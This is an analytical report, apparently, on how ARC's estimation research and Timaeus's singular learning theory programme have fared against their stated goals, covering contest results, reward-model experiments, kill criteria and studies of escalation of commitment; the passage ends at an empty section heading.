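The most complete result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In this paper the weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

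The method, cumulant propagation, runs no inputs through the network. It tracks a statistical summary of all possible inputs from one layer to the next. Cumulants are the numbers that make up the summary. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The summary of the inputs is known exactly. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants by a simple exact rule, so the difficult step is the non-linear function φ. If the values Z entering it follow a bell curve, the covariance of two neurons i and j afterwards is

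Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σ (1/k!) × aᵢₖ × aⱼₖ × Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where the coefficients a depend on φ and on each neuron's average and variance. In a network of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n. At width 256 this is 1/16, so the second term is of order 1/256 and the third of order 1/4,096, and the algorithm can soon stop adding terms. It cannot do this for a neuron paired with itself, because a variance is not small, so it treats those cases separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network grew wider. Their theory had predicted exactly that, which is some evidence that the theory was doing real work.

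They proved that, for a fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² while their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², which makes it faster by a factor of the width, n. The proof covers polynomial functions φ and accuracy high enough that sampling would need at least on the order of n² runs.

In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and width 256, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The comparison was reasonably fair. The researchers established the true averages with about 17 billion samples. They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points evenly, but it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 10 at most. However, they measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, and they acknowledge that minor operations take up most of their program's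 running time.

ARC cares more about rare events than about averages. In a further test, the network's output was counted as an event when the last value exceeded a threshold. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation kept its error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and outperformed every alternative until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

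The methods do worse against sampling as networks get deeper. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when the researchers tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and K is the highest order tracked. If so, the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, and at K = 3 doubling the depth multiplies the squared error by eight.

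### Small trained networks

A misaligned AI system would be dangerous because of what it learned in training, and random networks have learned nothing. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in January 2026, tests the MSP on very small trained networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC presented them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely.

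The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller. Its decision depends on a quantity of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients take different values in different regions of the plane. In most regions the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In two others they are equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs where the network is wrong. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. This estimate took a handful of calculations instead of tens of thousands of samples, and it is very close to the measured error rate.

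ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which counts in bits every check that could have come out differently. The argument above used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients and 22 for the two near-equalities, 40 in all. ARC thinks training needed about that much selection to find the network, so little about the network remains unexplained.

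Going region by region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. It roughly matched sampling and considers the network more or less understood. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out that five of the neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest when one particular number is left out. It used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are too densely connected to interpret like this, and the approximations accumulate errors. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

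ARC therefore posed an open challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC proposes averaging the method's error over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. In August 2026 Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgoZoo networks would still be a huge milestone for ARC. A contestant in ARC's estimation contest replied that he had computed the network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but he kept the code private. His figure agreed with a sampled one to six decimal places. Independent figures would be expected to agree that closely only if the sample contained more than a hundred billion inputs, so these two were probably not independent. Even if his figure is correct, one figure for one network does not meet the challenge.

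### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks. Contestants submit a program that reads a network's weights and predicts the average value of each neuron in the final layer. Programs may use sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible ones not to use it.

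The contest has most of the features that ARC's earlier goals lacked. AIcrowd scores each program by its squared error, with a bonus for using less compute than allowed. It measures compute by counting arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The final ranking depends on a separate run on networks that no contestant has seen.

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. The next round kept the width and raised the depth to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The computing budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The best-performing methods in this round tended to be variations on sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

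Contestants' reports help explain why. The first edition of *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a contestant compiled from the published write-ups with the help of a language model, cites a team that measured the gain from ARC's third-order program. The gain fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. The fourth-order program ran out of memory. The baseline also improved when several teams replaced random inputs with a carefully balanced set of about 66,000 directions. One of those teams proved that, for an idealised version of the problem, no fixed set of that size with positive weights could do more than a fraction of a percent better.

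Another contestant found a quick way to rule out methods before building them. He took a working estimator, replaced one of its internal quantities with the true value, and measured the score. That score is a ceiling for any method that works by improving that quantity. By this test, a method with perfect knowledge of the averages and covariances at every layer would have come about fifth on the public leaderboard. He reported ruling out 54 families of methods this way, with roughly 15 minutes of computing for each.

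The contest's fixed score also attracted gaming. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed to an entry that used the same amount of computing on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones. He thought this was very unlikely to be chance. jamesrahenry reports that two entries with implausibly good scores disappeared from the top of the leaderboard after a final rescore in August.

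For the next round, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, and said this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The depth-to-width ratio in Wu and colleagues' conjecture went from 1/8 back to 1/64, the same as in their main experiment. The change was legitimate, since ARC had claimed an advantage only for wide networks. But the organisers chose the new networks after seeing the old result, so a win for cumulant methods in this round cannot cancel their loss in the one before.

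Such methods did far better. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described an entry, then ranked about tenth, that was built on Wu and colleagues' third-order algorithm. The original algorithm would have exceeded the computing budget 3.7 times over. The improved version scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. A language model wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. However, some of the method is not deduced from the weights. 504aldo found that a simple multiple of the covariances could replace most of the fourth-order cumulants, and set the multiples by fitting them to eight sample networks, without knowing why the rule works. The leaders scored better still but had not revealed their methods.

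Both rounds had closed by December 2026. Submissions to the second ended on 17 October, and a contestant citing the rules gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The September figures are provisional because they come from the public leaderboard rather than the final run on unseen networks. A 200-fold gap is unlikely to vanish on new networks of the same shape, but the order of the leading entries could easily change.

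### The gap between random and trained networks

The networks in the second round had 16.8 million weights, all random, while the largest trained network that ARC more or less understands has 32 weights. For a random network, the explanation π can be empty because there is no learned structure to describe. ARC is betting that it can first produce good estimates for random networks and then work out how to adjust those estimates after each step of training.

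There is little evidence yet that the second half of this will work. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training succeeded but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees on their estimates no longer hold once training has begun. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress, though not a solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. For the general case, the researchers suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. In ARC's 2026 research overview, Michael Winer acknowledges that the group does not yet have a good way to write down the structured part.

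ARC also has a theoretical reason for insisting on observing training. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training creates it.

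David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to doubt that the agenda could work. His most important objection is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and no study of its weights will show why the man had that name. An explanation therefore has to accept some facts as given, but it is then unclear what stops it from also accepting "the model behaves well when asked to", which is the behaviour ARC needs to explain.

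A related worry is that a procedure that rewards unified explanations might use up its computing budget before it reaches anything to do with deception. For example, if a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but has never connected the two, the procedure might spend that budget rediscovering gravity. Matolcsi also pointed out that an AI using outside tools succeeds partly because the tools work, which cannot be determined from its weights. And if a company only retrained an existing model, ARC could not observe the original training.

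Matolcsi had doubts even about the mathematics. ARC assumes that every surprising pattern has a reasonably short explanation, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true. The conjecture says that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size that is a multiple of four.

An ARC researcher conceded in 2025 that no realistic application could avoid the problem of facts taken as given. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system must have an explanation. Only facts about outside data may be taken as given, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little to state, whereas "this model always behaves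 well" is about as complicated as the model. Christiano thinks the question of what to explain first largely disappears, because ARC now wants a single explanation about as large as the network, with the estimator working out unimportant details as its computing budget allows.

These replies are clearer than what Matolcsi was objecting to, but they are still plans. Nobody has produced such an explanation for a trained network of any size that matters. The main advantage of the replies is that ARC has one less excuse for failure. If its prediction of how losing the queen affects a chess program's chances is no more accurate than playing out games, ARC can no longer say that the effect was impossible to explain. Christiano accepts this and welcomes the prospect of failing faster.

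### What would count as failure

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. He gave the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, which he thought was enough to slightly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He added that if the bet was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He did not say what evidence would show that it was failing. He thought it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical.

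Elsewhere he wrote that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it does not scale as well as the training process itself. This matches the time limit in the "train and explain" version of the MSP. Winer's "huge red flag" is continued failure to find good toy examples, and it concerns a different part of the plan, turning structure into useful advice for an estimator.

| Condition or test | Date | Threshold | Judge | Decision if missed |
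|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: failure may show within 6 to 12 months | February to August 2027 | None | None | None |
| Christiano: methods must scale as well as training | None | Cost of training | None | Drop the method |
| Winer: continued lack of toy examples | None | None | None | None |
| AlgZoo's 432-parameter challenge | None | Sampling's accuracy at equal cost | Anyone, since the models are public | None |
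| White-Box Estimation Challenge, second round | 17 October 2026 | None beyond the ranking | AIcrowd | None |

None of these is a complete kill criterion. The contest comes closest in form, but it concerns random networks, and ARC never said what it would conclude if sampling won. When sampling won a round, the organisers changed the networks. The AlgZoo challenge concerns the right kind of network and has a precise threshold, but it has no deadline.

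The AlgZoo challenge could easily have a deadline of August 2027, with AIcrowd doing the scoring. Matolcsi in effect gave the sceptic's view of a harder version in 2025, when he wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by one method that explained several networks performing different tasks. Suppose a viable programme had a 30% chance of managing this within a year and a non-viable one had a 2% chance. Starting from Christiano's 10%, success would raise the estimate of viability to about 63%, but failure would lower it only to about 7%. As with the "very hard" milestone discussed earlier, success would therefore be a good reason to expand the work, but failure would be a poor reason to stop it.

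Winer's toy examples are a better candidate for a stopping rule because they are much easier. If a viable programme would find one within a year 90% of the time and an unviable one 40% of the time, a year without one would cut the estimated probability that the programme is viable from 10% to about 2%. These figures are guesses, and people at ARC could supply better ones. They would also have to say in advance which examples count as non-trivial, and agree on someone outside the group to decide whether they had found one.

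## What singular learning theory set out to show and how it has scored

The SLT programme started with Watanabe's mathematics and had to find out whether it holds for real networks, whereas ARC started with a goal and had to invent most of the mathematics. When Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, it planned to work on singular learning theory and eventually to build evaluations of AI systems based on understanding them. In its first progress update, in February 2024, Timaeus named two main uncertainties. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning, which depended on whether anyone could estimate its central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions. Timaeus also said it would judge this basic science by what it contributed to alignment.

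### What the theory predicts

After seeing n examples, Watanabe's idealised learner believes most in the settings of the weights that predicted them well. Its belief in a solution is the total over all the settings close to that solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the main result, which simplifies to:

F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

L is the solution's average error per example (its loss), λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), and log is the natural logarithm. The free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the learner's belief in the solution, up to a constant shared by all solutions, so belief is highest for the solution with the lowest F. The full formula also has terms that grow more slowly.

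Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 40. B is more accurate but more complex.

| Examples seen | F for A | F for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,268 | A |
| 100,000 | 30,115 | 29,461 | B |

A and B are equally likely at about 31,000 examples. Within about a thousand examples around that point, the odds go from roughly 90 to 1 in favour of A to 90 to 1 in favour of B. This sudden switch is a phase transition in the SLT sense. If A and B had the same loss, the learner would keep preferring A, because they would differ only in their LLC.

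In the models of classical statistics, λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. For example, with one parameter w and a loss of w², the learner's total belief is the integral of exp(−nw²), which is √(π/n). Its negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant, so λ is ½. Each additional parameter that the data determine adds another ½.

A neural network's λ falls below d/2 because the data leave many directions in weight space free, and a free direction adds nothing to λ. For example, doubling the weights going into a typical neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change what the network computes. Other directions are only partly free. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that a direction adds ¼ if the loss rises as the fourth power of a change in the weights instead of the square.

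### A network with two weights

Ji and colleagues also give an example small enough to work by hand. A network has two weights, u and v, and only their sum matters. The correct sum is 0, so the loss is (u + v)². Weights of 0.7 and −0.7 are as good as 0 and 0, because the loss stays the same when u rises and v falls by the same amount. Counting parameters therefore overstates λ, giving 2/2 = 1.

The LLC describes how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If both weights range from −1 to 1, those with a loss below 0.01 form a diagonal strip with an area of 0.39, and those with a loss below 0.0025 form a strip with an area of about 0.20. Dividing the permitted loss by 4 halves the area, so the area shrinks as the loss to the power ½, and λ is ½. If the loss were u² + v², the good weights would form a disc, the same reduction in loss would cut its area to a quarter,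 and λ would be 1.

Nobody can measure such areas in a network with millions of weights, so researchers sample instead. They start at the trained network and repeatedly make small training adjustments with random noise added, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Then they calculate

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network),

where β is a setting that controls how far the samples spread. In the example, the sampled values of u + v follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½, which agrees with the areas.

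In practice, sampling also needs a penalty of strength γ to keep the samples from drifting to a different solution. The estimate in the example then becomes nβ / (2nβ + γ/2). With nβ = 100, γ = 4 gives 0.495, but γ = 400 gives 0.25. The researcher has to choose γ, and a real network usually has no known answer to check the choice against.

### Measuring the LLC in large networks

The LLC's true value is known mostly for simple cases such as deep linear networks. Timaeus reported in its first update that researchers had estimated the LLC accurately in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. This was a real test because the estimates could have disagreed with the theory.

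In early 2025 Timaeus published a review of its work, *Timaeus in 2024*, which reported that its techniques now ran on models with billions of parameters. Timaeus concluded that this had eliminated its main concerns about tractability. It had feared that large models would need a prohibitive number of samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent measurements. Consistent measurements can still be inaccurate, though, since a tether that is too tight also produces them.

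Ji and colleagues studied this problem in November 2026 using Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints from its training. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, and the model's predictions changed. When the tether was tight enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little besides the tether.

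They therefore measured the model one component at a time, only within a region where its predictions barely changed. Two of their findings are awkward for the programme. First, ordinary curvature typically accounted for all but about 0.03% of the estimate inside that region, and statisticians have long measured this curvature without SLT, using Fisher information. Second, the estimate did not settle. In the two-weight example it levels off at ½ as nβ grows, but in Pythia-1B a hundredfold increase in the corresponding setting raised it about 16-fold. The model has directions of every degree of steepness, so they don't divide clearly into constrained and free ones.

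These measurements cover only one model and one artificial task. Still, they suggest that only half of the scaling milestone has been met. Timaeus can compute an estimate for a large language model, but nobody has shown that this estimate is the LLC of Watanabe's theory. It might still be useful as a relative measure, if it rises and falls when something important changes.

### Stages of learning

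Most of the evidence that real networks follow the theory's predictions comes from that sort of relative measurement. In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC while training a language model with 3 million parameters and a 50,000-parameter network that learned linear regression. Both developed in stages, and some boundaries between stages showed up in the LLC but not in the loss. In the language model, the stages matched particular patterns in text, such as common pairs of words and phrases that recur within a document.

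An experiment described in *Timaeus in 2024* comes closer to the contest between A and B. The researchers trained networks on varying numbers of regression tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method. With an intermediate number, the networks first learned the general method and then switched to memorising. The memorising solution was more accurate on the training tasks but had a higher LLC, which rose with the number of tasks. SLT accounts for all three results, including the odd intermediate one.

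By early 2025 Timaeus considered the theory scientifically validated, but *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview written for mathematicians, describes the work on stages as limited to relatively small networks, with preliminary validation.

Timaeus first treated phase transitions as a basic unit of structure. Its experiments found stages, but these were not necessarily fast in training steps, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages", as biologists do. It also stopped predicting that all structure would form in stages, and predicted only that enough of the important structure would do so to make the approach worthwhile. In Lakatos's terms, this was a respectable change to the protective belt, because the revised claim had led to the discovery of boundaries that the loss curve did not show. But the revised claim is harder to refute. If a stage can last any length of time and some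 structure can form outside the stages, a gradual training run is no longer evidence against the theory.

Pythia-1B's training was one such run. Ji and colleagues found that the model learned to match brackets gradually and never very well, reaching 59.5% accuracy. They divided it into 144 components and tracked the curvature of each through training. The curvatures mostly changed together, with a median pairwise correlation of 0.91. That looks more like one slow trend than a series of separate structures forming, although a skill the model never mastered is not an ideal test.

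They also checked whether the LLC could identify the components that matter. They switched off each component in turn, ranked the components by how much the model's bracket predictions changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by LLC. The correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, which is fairly good, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Some drop was likely because they had identified the bracket mechanism on the artificial strings, but a developer would need the method to work on natural text.

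### From reading a network to steering it

Since 2025 the programme has relied less on the LLC and more on susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* introduced in April of that year. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied them to a transformer with 3 million parameters and separated groups of components whose functions researchers already knew. A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would respond if training gave slightly more weight to one example. In symbols it is

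χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the property, ℓ is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance across networks sampled near the trained one. If the sampled networks that do unusually well on an example also tend to have more of the property, then more weight on that example should increase the property. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without training the network again.

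*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 pieces of text in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. The results fell into 510 interpretable groups, such as exponents in mathematics or commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders, a more established tool, had found in Pythia-70M, a model five times as large. The groups also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

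Wang and Murfet ran the calculation in reverse, choosing a change they wanted in the network and solving for the training data that should produce it. They call this method patterning. In the 3-million-parameter model they targeted the induction circuit, which continues a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. When they gave the relevant words no weight in training, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. When they gave them four times the usual weight, it formed sooner, and the model often had three of the attention heads that do the copying instead of one or two. The susceptibilities picked out the relevant words, which is more impressive than the effect on the circuit, since one might have guessed that a network needs to see repetition to learn to copy it.

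Their other experiment is closer to the worry about alignment. They trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()()). The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as ))((, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. Of 100 networks trained in the ordinary way, most had learned to count, and the average accuracy on those strings was 31%.

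Wang and Murfet then found the types of training string that made one rule more complex than the other, and added more of them. When they added strings intended to penalise nesting, all 100 newly trained networks became counters, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. Adding strings intended to penalise counting raised the average to 50%. Both changes were in the intended direction, even though both rules gave the same answer on every added string.

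The LLC changed as predicted in only one of the two cases. The strings meant to penalise nesting raised its LLC and hardly affected that of counting, as predicted. The strings meant to penalise counting should have raised the LLC of counting, but the LLC fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for an approximation that holds only for tiny changes. A funder who had asked for the predicted behaviour would have recorded two successes, while one who had asked for the predicted LLCs would have recorded one success and one failure.

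The researchers also had networks of both kinds to start with, so they could measure how each example affected each rule. A developer trying to steer a frontier model away from deception probably won't have an honest copy and a deceptive copy to compare.

### A test on a reward model

The first practical trial came in September 2026. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and most reward models give too much credit to long or heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to correct this in a 9-billion-parameter model. They calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs (a preferred answer and a rejected one) affected the model's performance on RM-Bench, a standard test. They then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. For about 5% of the pairs the calculated weight was negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected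 answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, normal (both answers have the same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy (style favours the right answer) | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 (a separate test) | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The method reduced the bias without making the model more accurate overall. Most of the gain on hard questions was in ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 30% to 66%. Accuracy on the hard code questions did not change. A simpler scheme that weighted pairs only by answer length did far worse.

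One serious side effect was that accuracy fell from 96% to 52%, little better than guessing, on easy questions that touch on safety but deserve a proper answer. Wang and colleagues suspected the 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and an experiment confirmed that these pairs were largely responsible. They then chose a finer target, which raised the score on hard questions by 10.2 points and the overall score by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Tracing the fault to particular training data may be the most useful result for safety so far, because a developer could act on it directly. The weights also worked, without recalculation, on models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

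It is less clear how much credit SLT deserves. A rival method, SteerRM, switches off the internal features that respond to formatting, without retraining or SLT. Its best reported gain on hard questions is 13.2 points, against 14.2 for patterning, though on a different reward model. Wang and colleagues also note that their covariance formula closely resembles formulas in older statistics. SLT helps to justify estimating it from samples, but the method might well have worked even if networks did not learn in stages. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was a held-out test.

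### Joar Skalse's objection

In November 2023 the alignment researcher Joar Skalse published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which Timaeus mentioned in its first update. He argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise to examples they have not seen. Under the theory, the learner favours solutions with a low LLC, but whether these are sensible depends on how a network turns its weights into behaviour.

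A made-up machine with 100 dials illustrates the problem. When the first dial points left, the machine looks up its answers in a memorised table, and the other 99 dials have no effect. When it points right, the machine follows a sensible rule, but only if each of the other dials has exactly the right value. The table has an LLC of 0, and the rule has an LLC of 99/2 = 49.5. If both fit the training data, Watanabe's learner will settle on the table. An SLT explanation of generalisation would need to include a reason why real networks do not resemble this machine.

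Skalse also objected that the theory describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, where older theories already explain a good deal. Murfet replied in the comments that SLT was not yet a theory of deep learning, and that he too saw the infinite-data limit as one of the main open questions. Wang and Murfet still call the link between Watanabe's learner and ordinary training a hypothesis. They cite as evidence a 2021 paper that Skalse co-wrote with Mingard and others.

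The objection weakens SLT more as an explanation than as a tool for alignment. A safety researcher does not need the solution with the lowest LLC to be a good one. If it is a shortcut, the researcher wants to know so they can change the data and get training to find something else. In the bracket experiment, counting was the unwanted rule and ordinary training usually produced it, but the researchers could still shift the outcome. They could not have learned from the theory that nesting was the rule people wanted.

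### What would have counted as failure

Several results could have counted against the programme. The LLC estimates might have been wrong in deep linear networks, or might have stayed flat while a network was visibly learning something new. But the February 2024 update did not specify such results in advance. It named the uncertainties and also reported that recent work had already significantly reduced them. At least two of the papers it cited are good evidence for the theory but less useful as milestones, because they were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched.

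Timaeus published several dated targets in the 2024 update and in *Timaeus in 2024*. Meeting some of them would show that the theory is true or that people can compute with it, and meeting others would show that it makes AI safer.

| Target | What it would show | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a view on whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | Theory works | Mid-2024 | No verdict in *Timaeus in 2024* |
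| Analyse GPT-2 | Theory works | End of 2024 | Reached a similar or larger scale |
| Complete the next work on susceptibilities | Theory works | About April 2025 | Met |
| Apply the tools to tens of billions of parameters | Theory works | End of 2025 | Largest model that Ji and colleagues list in November 2026 has 9 billion |
| Finish projects on memorised test answers and on theft of model weights | AI safer | April 2025 | A related paper on compressing models came out in October 2025 |
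| Show concrete safety improvements in frontier models | AI safer | Between mid-2025 and early 2026 | Missed; the closest result is the reward model of September 2026 |

The programme has done better on its theoretical targets than on its safety targets. Timaeus drew the same distinction in early 2025, when it wrote that its results did not yet establish that the science would improve safety. None of the targets came with a decision to stop or change direction if the group missed it, so none was a kill criterion.

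The two kinds of target should change a funder's estimate by different amounts. Suppose the funder starts with a 10% chance that the programme will make AI safer, as in the example bet. An able group could probably scale up its estimator even if the theory were useless for safety, so the funder might put the chance of reaching that milestone at 90% if the programme will make AI safer and 70% if it won't. Success then raises the estimate only to 12.5%. Another milestone might be to beat the best rival method at removing biases that an outsider has chosen, in several reward models. If the funder put the same two chances at 50% and 10%, success would raise the estimate to 36% and failure would lower it to about 6%. These percentages are guesses, but the group could set a target like the second one now, with SteerRM and older methods of tracing training data as baselines.

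### Why Timaeus joined a larger organisation

Timaeus grew quickly on the strength of its early results. It went from four people and $145,000 in October 2023 to eight people and about $2.5 million for the year by early 2025, slightly more than the example bet costs annually. In June 2026 its leaders and members of AISI's alignment team founded a new non-profit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, and Timaeus stopped being a separate organisation.

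The founders gave two main reasons in Resolution's launch announcement. First, they wrote of the existing theory groups that "none of these have yet succeeded" in affecting how developers build frontier models. Second, they thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and that theorists could have an effect in time only by automating much of their research, which takes more engineering than a small non-profit can afford.

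Their other reason was that SLT "might give us the knobs", they wrote, "but not the settings for those knobs". It might show when and how to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hoped to get that from scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In early 2025 Timaeus had already described SLT as only a starting point for alignment methods, but it had not yet tied its plans to a particular partner.

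The research continued after the merger. Murfet and Hoogland were among Resolution's founders, and the reward-model paper, published three months later, listed Resolution as the affiliation of all three authors. The merger was an expansion in staff, since Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 people within two years. It was also a modest change of direction, because SLT became one of several bets and no longer had to justify an organisation by itself. The announcement did not mention the targets Timaeus had missed. If SLT turns out to be a dead end for safety, its researchers can now move to other work without closing an organisation, but outsiders may find it harder to tell that this has happened.

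## Time limits and rules for stopping

Timaeus aimed to show concrete safety improvements in frontier models by early 2026, missed the target and carried on. That may have been the right decision, but the group had never said what it would do if it missed. Psychologists have long suspected that people in this position carry on too often, especially if they chose the course themselves.

### Why people continue too long

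In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. Half of all the students then saw five years of results in which the chosen division recovered and the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the divisions. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students who had made the first choice and seen it go badly gave that division 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million. Those whose choice had gone well gave it 46.0%, about $9 million.

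The usual explanation is that people who feel responsible for a bad decision try to justify it by making it succeed. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to tell which division would earn more, so either choice could be defended. A division that is doing badly may need the money more. The experiment showed that responsible people decide differently after bad news, but it did not show that they decide wrongly.

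The effect has also been hard to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues reused Staw's case but changed the investment to advertising or product design, and made seven comparisons with 365 students. In five, the students put slightly more into their first choice after good results than after bad. The two exceptions came when the results covered five quarters instead of five years, but neither difference was statistically significant. Perhaps some of those students thought it was too early to judge, as researchers tend to say about a theory in its second year.

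Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's text into Polish and analysed 365 people. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. They left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of that choice, which could matter if self-justification causes the effect. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran an economics experiment and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

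There is firmer evidence for the related sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 62 samples of people deciding whether to continue a project and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. This means, roughly, that a random person who had spent a lot would be keener to continue than a random person who had spent little about 62% of the time, instead of 50%. Individual results varied widely. Familiarity with economics did not significantly protect people, and the effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first decision and the next, as it has when a funder reviews a grant after a year or more.

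### Limits set in advance

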